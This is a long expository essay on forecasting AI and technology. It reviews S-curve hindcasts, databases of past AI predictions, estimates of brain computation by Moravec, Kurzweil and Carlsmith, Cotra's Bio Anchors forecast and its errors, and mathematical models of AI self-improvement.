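Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, tested S-curves on 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as lumens per watt for lamps or dots per square inch for printers. The measures came from a 2005 study by Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, which had looked for a single S-curve in each technology and found long plateaus broken by sudden jumps.

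The 2012 study built a forecasting model on that pattern, in which performance stays flat for a while and then steps up. The model uses a technology's own history and those of the other technologies to predict how long the next flat period will last and how large the next step will be. The team held back the last five years of each series and forecast them with this model, an exponential, three kinds of S-curve (logistic, Bass and Gompertz), and the assumption that performance would not change.

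| Method | Median error (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|
| Steps and waits | 0.20 |
| No change | 0.24 |
| Logistic | 0.27 |
| Bass | 0.28 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 |
| Exponential | 0.45 |

The S-curves were clearly more accurate than the exponential, and assuming no progress was more accurate than all four smooth curves. But when the team added information such as a technology's age and the number of its competitors, the exponential's error fell to 0.30, close to the logistic's 0.31, and the step-and-wait model's error fell to 0.13. So the evidence for irregular progress is stronger than the evidence that S-curves forecast better than exponentials.

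"No change" also did well partly because of the technologies chosen. Incandescent lamps improved by about 2% a year, so ignoring five years of progress produces an error of only about 10%. For anything that doubled every 18 months, the same assumption would be wrong by a factor of ten. Few of the 25 technologies improved nearly that fast. Kryder's law, a rule of thumb for hard drives, implied a doubling of storage density every 13 months, but Sood and colleagues found that magnetic storage had taken 28 months to double on average. The hindcasts also covered roughly the same five years, so one unusual period could have influenced the whole ranking.

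Cost data look smoother than this partly because average costs combine many products and many small improvements in manufacturing, whereas the best product on sale improves only when a company launches a better one. The average wait between steps was just over a year for magnetic storage and nearly twenty years for incandescent lamps. During a wait, a technology that will improve again looks the same as one that has reached its ceiling, and an analyst who fits a logistic curve then will probably put the ceiling too low.

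Rival technologies also traded the lead before one replaced the other. Liquid crystal displays first overtook cathode ray tubes in screen resolution in 1996, but tubes regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Sony had kept investing in tubes, and in 2006 it had to seek a joint venture with Samsung, which had backed liquid crystals. A succession of S-curves can keep a long trend going, as Kurzweil argues, but people living through a changeover may not know which curve to extend.

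### Dated forecasts of AI

Forecasts of AI also have a track record. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some indication of when machines would match human abilities. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

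The forecasts often disagreed by fifty years or more, but 34 of the 95 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Good, for example, guessed in 1962 that it would arrive in 1978. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they followed a similar pattern. If forecasters were extending one trend to one threshold, the predicted date would stay fixed as the years passed. Instead it tended to stay about twenty years away, which suggests that something other than the trend was setting it. Kurzweil is an exception, having consistently predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, by convincing a judge in conversation that it is human.

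The study also originally reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The overall count of 34 doesn't depend on who was classified as an expert.

Many people suspect that forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. Pattie Maes of MIT had looked at people who publicly predicted mind uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that each of them expected the technology around the time they would turn seventy. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept the data.

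The AI predictions do not support this version of the law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts later compared forecasters' ages with the number of years until they expected AI. If people tended to predict AI near the end of their own lives, older forecasters would give much shorter times, but the correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero. Predictions of mind uploading might still follow the law, since uploading could save the forecaster from death more directly than human-level AI would.

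A weaker claim, that many people expect AI at some point in their lifetimes, is probably true, and Kelly's small search supported it. But this is poor evidence of wishful thinking, because anyone under sixty who predicts AI in "twenty years" is usually predicting it within their lifetime, whether or not they have thought about death.

### From cheaper technology to intelligence

Some forecasters in the database predicted when computers would match some measured property of the brain and concluded that AI would arrive then. Armstrong and Sotala call this type of forecast "Moore's law hence AI". They object that it treats AI as a matter of "grind", meaning steady work by many people, which is fairly predictable. If AI also needs new insights, nobody can extrapolate its arrival date from a trend. The forecasters often gave no argument that insights were unnecessary. Hindcasts of technology costs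 can't show this either, because they only compare predicted costs with later ones.

Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, and that any such forecast would need much wider error bars than a forecast of grind. If machines can supply insights, and get better at it with more computing, grind and insight are less separate than they seemed in 2012.

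Samples of past technologies also overrepresent the ones that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which excluded technologies that companies soon abandoned. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost in their data rose by about 14% a year. A forecaster in the early days of nuclear power could not have known to leave it out. For several decades, experts' forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

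This bias is a smaller problem for silicon chips, which have improved for decades, than for whatever might replace them. Predicting which new technology will succeed is a different task from extrapolating the record of an established one. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reports that MIT's *Technology Review* did poorly at forecasting breakthrough technologies. The hindcasts therefore give some support to a forecast that stays within present chip technology, and much less to one that needs a successor, such as reversible computers, to arrive on time.

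At the transistor's rate of improvement, the error band in the table is about nine years wide for a forecast ten years ahead and 19 years wide for one thirty years ahead. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by up to a factor of 10,000, and improvement by that factor takes 18 years at the same rate. A forecaster's choice of threshold from among these estimates can therefore move the predicted date by about as much as the full width of the error band on a thirty-year forecast.

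## Comparing computers with the brain

No instrument measures the brain's computing speed, so forecasters have to estimate their threshold by comparing neural tissue with computers. Moravec based his estimate on a part of the nervous system whose function he already knew how to program.

### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina is the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons, but the optic nerve carries its output to the brain along only about a million fibers. In Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, each fiber reports on one small patch of the image and signals an edge or a movement there. The retina seems to process about ten such images a second, which makes ten million detections. Robot vision programs need about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes:

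10 million detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimeters, about 100,000 times that of the retina, so matching the brain takes:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without imitating the individual cells.

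The step from retina to brain is the weakest part of Moravec's estimate. In the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³, a tenth of his later figure. He then switched to scaling by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Sandberg objected to the switch because the two tissues have different structures. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which he said would imply only 1 to 10 million MIPS. He also made a separate estimate from the signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, at least 1,000 times as much.

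Moravec replied that two small neurons take the same material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should have maximized computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. But he admitted that the retina might be atypical in either direction. It has to be thin and transparent, which may have led to unusually well-packed circuits or ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use.

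Chess seemed to offer an independent check on the estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess computation was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply one thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, and took the close match between him and Deep Blue as support for the estimate.

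This check is weak because nobody has measured that efficiency. If the brain estimate had been 100 times higher, an efficiency of 1 in 3,000 would have seemed just as reasonable for an organ that did not evolve to play chess. The comparison also depends on software. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

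### From capacity to a date

Moravec also needed a price to forecast when humanlike machines would arrive. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already run at a few million MIPS, but he saw no reason for anyone to use a $20 million machine to do what any person could do. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

Moravec then extended his chart of the computing that $1,000 buys and estimated that it would match the brain in the 2020s. A laptop he cited a year later offered about 500 MIPS for $1,600, or roughly 300 MIPS per $1,000, so 100 million MIPS was about 18 doublings away. At one doubling a year, the pace of the late 1990s, $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2017. The date would be about 2026 if each doubling took 18 months, as in the 1980s, and about 2036 if it took two years, the postwar rate.

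Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts his earlier forecasts. The table adds the two versions of a later magazine article.

| Written | Operations per second | Basis | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | switching operations in the brain | a million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | the same | supercomputer | late 1990s |
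| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | retina, scaled by neuron count | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | retina, scaled by volume | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| 1999 | 10¹⁴ | retina, scaled by weight | personal computer | 2029–2039 |
| 2008 | 10¹⁴ | retina, scaled by weight | personal computer | 2028–2038 |

Between the mid-1980s and 1998, Moravec's target became 100 times harder, because it now required ten times the speed at a tenth of the price. His predicted date hardly changed, because computing had become cheaper faster than he expected. The forecast's stability was therefore partly luck, since two large errors roughly cancelled out.

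The last two rows clear up a misunderstanding about when Moravec lengthened his forecast. He did so between 1998 and 1999. His original 1999 version of *Rise of the Robots* already gave 30 or 40 years for closing the gap. Scientific American's 2008 version, which the magazine put online in 2009, says "only about 20 or 30 years", and Grace (2015) read this as Moravec lengthening his forecast because computing costs had stopped falling so fast. Both versions expect a robot with human intellect by 2040. The earlier delay is hard to explain, since the 1999 article puts the gap at a factor of a million and says that computing per dollar was doubling every year, which would close the gap in 20 years.

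The $1,000 price matters as much as the estimate of the brain. Grace calculated that a machine able to replace a worker on $50 an hour for three years would be worth around $1 million. A forecaster who accepts that figure should expect people to start buying such machines when they cost $1 million instead of $1,000, which is 12 years earlier at her rate of a tenfold improvement every four years.

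### Other estimates of the brain

In 1999 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near* he used 10¹⁶, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

In a 2008 study, Sandberg and Bostrom asked what it would take to emulate a brain, that is, to copy its workings in software closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. The answer depends on how much biological detail matters. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the three levels of detail that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered most plausible, with the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power for each.

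| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Year, if supercomputer trends continue | Year, if ordinary computer trends continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which neurons fire, and when | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations within cells | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

The choice of price trend moves each date by 23 to 43 years. The earliest date from the faster trend has already proved too early. In 2020 a leading chip, Nvidia's V100, cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so $1 million bought only about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the 2019 forecast required.

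An emulation has to reproduce how the brain works, but a forecast of AI needs only a machine that can do the same tasks. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, examined how much computing power this easier goal requires. He wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only bridge available to study is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge can show that some number of bricks would be enough, but a cleverer design might use far fewer.

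Carlsmith considered four methods and gave the most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the signals between cells. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons. A neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Kurzweil's count of 10¹⁴ connections is within Carlsmith's range, so most of the difference between their estimates comes from Kurzweil's figure of 200 calculations a second per connection.

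The functional method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate movement, signal that something expected has failed to appear, and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though they may use far more computation than the task requires. The factor for scaling up to the whole brain is also uncertain, ranging from 1,000 to a million depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, mass or energy.

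The limit method starts from the brain's power consumption, about 20 watts. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This is not a strict cap on the computation a machine would need to match the brain, since the brain may not work by erasing bits as chips do. The communication method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, compares how fast brains and computers move information.

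| Method | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from Moravec's retina figure | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Functional, from neural networks that model the retina | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Functional, from image recognition and the visual cortex | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | at most about 7 × 10²¹, if each operation erases one bit |
| Communication | from under 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and gave a less than 10% chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹. The agreement between methods is less reassuring than it looks because several inputs are guesses, including the share of the visual cortex used to recognize an image, which Carlsmith calls "very made-up".

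### How errors turn into years

If an estimate of the brain is wrong by a factor F and computing per dollar doubles every T years, the forecast date is wrong by:

T × log₂F years

A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, which take 10 years if computing doubles every 18 months and 13 years if it doubles every two years. Forecasters often cite this to argue that the exact threshold hardly matters. The table repeats the calculation for wider disagreements. Its last column uses 3.7 years, the doubling time that Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs after 2015.

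| Spread of estimates | Factor | Doublings | At 18 months | At 2 years | At 3.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec to Kurzweil | 10² | 6.6 | 10 years | 13 years | 25 years |
| Carlsmith's main range | 10⁴ | 13.3 | 20 years | 27 years | 49 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's three levels | 10⁷ | 23.3 | 35 years | 47 years | 86 years |
| All published estimates, 10¹² to 10²⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 53.2 | 80 years | 106 years | 197 years |

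The full spread exaggerates the uncertainty. AI Impacts collected the figures without reviewing them and found some implausible even at first glance. The highest is based on the assumption that protein structures inside neurons store and process bits. But even getting from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's main range would take two decades at the fast rate and almost five at the slow one. The argument that the threshold hardly matters holds only while computing is improving quickly, so it fails if the trend is an S-curve nearing its ceiling.

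### What $1,000 buys in 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast can now be checked, and the result depends on which kind of operation one counts. The comparison uses Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that launched at $999 in 2025, and a 16-core desktop processor, which costs less. If each core completes about four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, the processor executes about 3 × 10¹¹ instructions a second. The table compares peak speeds with Moravec's threshold of 10¹⁴.

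| Hardware and number format | Operations per second | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 16-core processor, ordinary instructions | 3 × 10¹¹ | 0.3% |
| RTX 5080, 32-bit numbers | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 56% |
| RTX 5080, 16-bit numbers | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 110% |
| RTX 5080, 4-bit numbers | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 900% |

Moravec measured computers by how fast they ran ordinary programs, and by that standard $1,000 of hardware still falls short of his forecast by a factor of about 300. But the 16-bit figure is the fairest measure for the parallel, low-precision work of neural networks, and by that measure his forecast was right. Adjusting for inflation favors his forecast further, since $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,000 today, though a graphics card also needs the rest of a computer, which adds to the price.

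The threshold may even have been crossed earlier. Grace converted Moravec's instructions into floating-point operations, using a relationship that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers, and got 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. A $699 graphics card reached that speed with 32-bit numbers in 2020. But the RTX 5080 is about 90 times too slow to reach Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ with 16-bit numbers and 11 times too slow with 4-bit ones.

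Memory has not kept up with speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes. He thought this confirmed his speed estimate, because computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and his figures for the brain had the same ratio. The RTX 5080 has 16,000 megabytes, about one six-thousandth of that amount. If a brain really needs that much quickly accessible memory, $1,000 does not yet buy the equivalent of a brain, and a forecast based on speed alone gives too early a date.

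### What AI could do at the threshold

Moravec predicted abilities as well as hardware. He expected machines with 100 million MIPS to abstract and generalize, and eventually to outperform people at everything, intellectual or physical. When graphics cards reached 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2020, the leading language model was OpenAI's GPT-3. It wrote fluent prose but often failed at simple reasoning, even though OpenAI had trained it on far more than one card.

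The robots were further behind. In both versions of the magazine article, Moravec predicted that by 2010 robots the size of people, with minds like a lizard's, would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Between 1999 and 2008 he raised his estimate of the computing power such a robot would need from 5,000 to 20,000 MIPS but kept the date. Computers with 20,000 MIPS were cheap by 2010, but no such robot was on sale.

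By 2015, Grace had noticed that renting enough computing to match Moravec's estimate cost about $3 an hour, far less than a skilled worker. If hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. Developments since then fit Moravec's forecasts better, though the AI systems of 2026 run in data centers on large numbers of expensive chips. The order in which he expected computers to master tasks has proved more accurate than his dates. He compared rising computer power to a flood that covers arithmetic first, then chess and theorem proving, and finally physical movement and hand-eye coordination.

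### Which researchers' computers matter

The main objection to all these forecasts is that a computer as fast as the brain does nothing without the right program. Moravec replied that AI had made little progress from 1960 to 1990 because researchers' computers had stayed at about 1 MIPS. As prices fell, laboratories bought cheaper machines for more people instead of faster machines. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and computers soon began to read text, recognize speech and steer vehicles.

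Hanson asked whose computers this argument was about. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, a funder could speed up progress enormously by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the fastest machine any researcher can use, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had a fast one before 1990, and Hanson thought some researchers did. He also suspected that Moravec's examples were a biased sample. Progress in vision, speech and chess had tracked hardware, but many researchers had avoided those fields because they knew computing power was the limit there. They worked on problems limited by how much knowledge a program contained, where faster machines might not help.

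Moravec answered that the exotic parallel computers of the time were nearly useless for AI. In 1992 he had tried one with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his workstation. He also worked through Hanson's suggestion with a small model, in which he assumed that computing per dollar doubles every year, a baseline machine has 100 MIPS, and AI needs 100 million MIPS.

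| Researchers | Computing for each, relative to baseline | Year the hardware is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Concentrating the computers a hundredfold gains only about six years, and Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time. Research depends partly on luck, he wrote, and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets. He thereby conceded much of Hanson's point, because a hardware trend alone cannot predict when progress will happen if progress also needs many researchers and experiments. Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, an equation for how the rate of discovery depends on both researchers and computing. If adding researchers did not reduce efficiency, he added, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the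 hardware became cheap enough.

Later events supported the view that the largest machines matter most. Companies gave a few teams far more computing power than a typical researcher has, and those teams produced GPT-3 and its successors. Moravec was wrong to think that nobody would use a supercomputer for AI, although he had given a reason to do so. He expected manufacturers to train robots on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, then copy the finished program into every robot. A company can recover the cost of an expensive machine if millions of customers use what it produces.

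### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen raised a more general version of the software objection in 2011. In "The Singularity Isn't Near", written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves for *Technology Review*, he argued that software as capable as a human mind would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialized knowledge and more elaborate theories to explain it, which slows them down. Allen called this the "complexity brake" and thought it would hold back brain science and AI even if hardware kept improving.

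Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a few days later that software improves exponentially too. A standard production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. After compression, the part of the genome that describes the brain comes to about 25 million bytes, far too little to specify each of 100 trillion connections. Most of the brain must therefore consist of repeated patterns that learning fills in.

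The planning example shows that algorithms can matter more than hardware, but it concerns a precisely defined problem, and nobody knew how to state the problem Allen was asking about. The genome argument limits how long the design can be but doesn't make it easier to find, just as knowing that a password has twelve characters does not reveal it. The argument also leaves out what cells and the environment contribute as the brain develops.

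Neither side expected developers to manage without a full theory of cognition, but they did so by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data. Carlsmith says that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. This got around much of the complexity brake, at least for language and programming. It also made part of the software problem measurable, since one can ask how much computation training takes.

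### From running a brain to training one

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast on that question. Her report, usually called "Bio Anchors", replaced the speed needed to run a brain (in FLOP/s) with the total number of operations (in FLOP) needed to train an AI system of comparable ability. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which would take one graphics card running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s more than 30 years.

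Cotra did not know how much training would be enough, so she took several biological quantities as "anchors" and gave each a weight. The lowest was the computation a person's brain performs while growing up. The highest was all the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution. In between, some anchors assumed a neural network that uses about as much computation as a brain, for which the cost of training is roughly:

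FLOP/s to run it × seconds per training example × number of examples

The middle term depends on how far ahead the system must plan. An example lasts about a second if the system learns from the next word in a sentence, but a system that must wait a year to find out whether a plan worked needs about 30 million times as much computation per example. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years.

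Cotra then projected how fast the computation available for training would grow as spending rose, chips became cheaper and algorithms became more efficient. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) puts the resulting median date in the 2050s. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median up to 2040.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach. He saw no known connection between the anchors and the computation AI would need, so he did not think averaging them could produce the answer. He also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably invent better ones sooner, which would make the calculation irrelevant.

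*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* develops the complaint about averaging. When a rough estimate multiplies five quantities, each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of four or five. But the method fails if one of the quantities is completely unknown. The essay's example is the evolutionary anchor, more than 90% of which comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose computation has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. Alexander had defended the report by arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast date. The essay replies that producing the evolutionary anchor casts doubt on the method's other estimates too.

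Alexander's defense shows that the median was stable, but this was because of how the weights happened to be distributed. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one year increases the compute needed for training by a factor of more than 10 million. At the growth rate Cotra assumed, that means a delay of more than 13 years.

### Why the date was wrong

The largest known error was in the trend. According to Alexander, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation, meaning the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. Estimates based on data from 2020 to 2025 put the growth at 10.7-fold, from 3.6 times as much computing and algorithms three times as efficient each year. If the threshold was about twelve orders of magnitude away in 2020, as he suggests, a constant rate gives these times:

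| Yearly growth | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude | Delay if the threshold is 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 3.6 years |
| 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 1.9 years |

The error in the growth rate moves the date by ten years, while a hundredfold error in the threshold moves it by two to four years. When the threshold is still far off, the date depends more on the growth rate than on the exact threshold.

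Most of the error came from the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year and warned that she had spent less time on this than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers improve fastest on narrow problems with clear benchmarks. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 system had become an easy task.

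Her starting point was also doubtful. She judged that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. *Open Thread 422* reports a reader's objection that this figure rested largely on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Such comparisons provide little information about the algorithms of any particular year, and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

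Corrected growth rates give a date close to current forecasts. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a term for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's version and got 2030. Alexander regards this as a partial vindication of the method. But the corrections came when many people already expected AI around 2030, and the 2030 date includes feedback that Cotra's model left out. The original report also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now favor.

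People still dispute whether Yudkowsky was right about new methods. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer before they answer. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* counts this as the kind of change he predicted. Each earlier GPT model used about 100 times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, so something else must explain much of the progress. Alexander thinks the move to longer computation was too small a change to count as a new paradigm. Either way, Yudkowsky's expectation of a date before 2050 now looks better than Cotra's original median.

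Cotra has since revised her forecast much further. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra (2026) put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10%, and thought it much more likely within three to five years. This milestone is narrower than the one in her report, and she based the new forecast on what AI systems can already do, without a biological anchor. The AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes AI forecasts, has made a similar change. Its model still extrapolates effective computation, but it sets the threshold for automating programming from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems complete.

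## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

A machine that matches human researchers accelerates progress only if its work brings the next machine sooner. Computer scientists and economists have modeled this feedback with equations since the 1980s. Their forecasts vary widely, depending on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how short each round of improvement can get.

### From a speed trend to an infinite value

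Genewein and colleagues credit Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, with first discussing hyperbolic growth from AI self-improvement. Ord retells the idea in its simplest form. Suppose that human researchers double computing speed every two years, and that programs then take over their work. After the next doubling, the programs think twice as fast, so they finish two years' worth of research in one year. The doubling after that takes half a year:

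2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, although each one takes the same amount of research as the last.

The original model, which Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out in two equations, also includes human scientists and a budget:

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. In the first equation, spending at rate R adds artificial researchers. In the second, computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose A so that people alone would double x every four years. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite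 after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years. Cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long, because machines bought later are much cheaper.

Solomonoff's equations assumed that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. He took the infinite value as a sign that the equations would stop applying before that point, but he thought growth of at least 100-fold was very likely. With R at 0.1, the community grows tenfold in about ten years and reaches 100-fold about a year later. That is about six weeks before the infinite value, and the equations only have to hold until then for his forecast to follow.

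*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Hans Moravec, 1999) first assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computing speed, V, so that V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, V becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought V = e^W too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But when computers add the knowledge, V still becomes infinite at a finite date under the weaker assumption V = W². If V = W, it grows exponentially.

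The same boundary appears in the sum of the steps. The table assumes that the first generation of machines takes two years to produce the second.

| Speed of the nth generation | Years per step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| doubles each time | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, … | 4 years |
| n² times the first | 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.13, … | 3.3 years |
| n times the first | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5, … | no limit |

In the last row, a thousand generations take 15 years and a million take 29, and the total time grows without limit. Ord puts the exact boundary only slightly above n, and a speed that grows as n^1.01 is enough to keep the total finite.

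Kurzweil doubted that a finite world could hold infinite knowledge. In a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec he preferred an equation that stays finite:

dA/dt = kA log A

In the product A log A, A could be the number of researchers and log A the benefit each one gets from the others. Kurzweil's example was the Internet, which does not become twice as useful to each user when the number of users doubles. If A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, it follows the double exponential A₀^(e^(kt)). For example, if A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 10⁸ after three and 10¹⁶ after four.

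This kind of growth occurs only under a narrow range of assumptions. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that squaring a similar log factor restores the finite-time singularity. Sandberg makes a related criticism of Kurzweil's earlier double-exponential model, in which spending on computers grows at a steady rate, independent of technology. If better technology also raised spending, that model would have a finite-time singularity too.

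### The exponent r

Economists usually write the feedback as a power law, where A is the capability or efficiency of AI:

dA/dt = kA^r

The table starts A at 1, growing by 10% a year.

| r | Shape | Each doubling, compared with the last | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Infinite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 2 times as long | 9,990 | none |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 1.4 times as long | 612 | none |
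| 1 | exponential | the same | 69 | none |
| 1.1 | hyperbolic | 0.93 times as long | 50 | year 100 |
| 1.5 | hyperbolic | 0.71 times as long | 19 | year 20 |
| 2 | hyperbolic | half as long | 10 | year 10 |

Every r above 1 leads to a singularity in the equation, but over a limited range, growth with an r of 1.1 looks much like exponential growth. It takes 50 years to grow 1,000-fold, while exponential growth takes 69.

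The economist Charles Jones provided the usual way to work out r. In his 1995 model of economic growth, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

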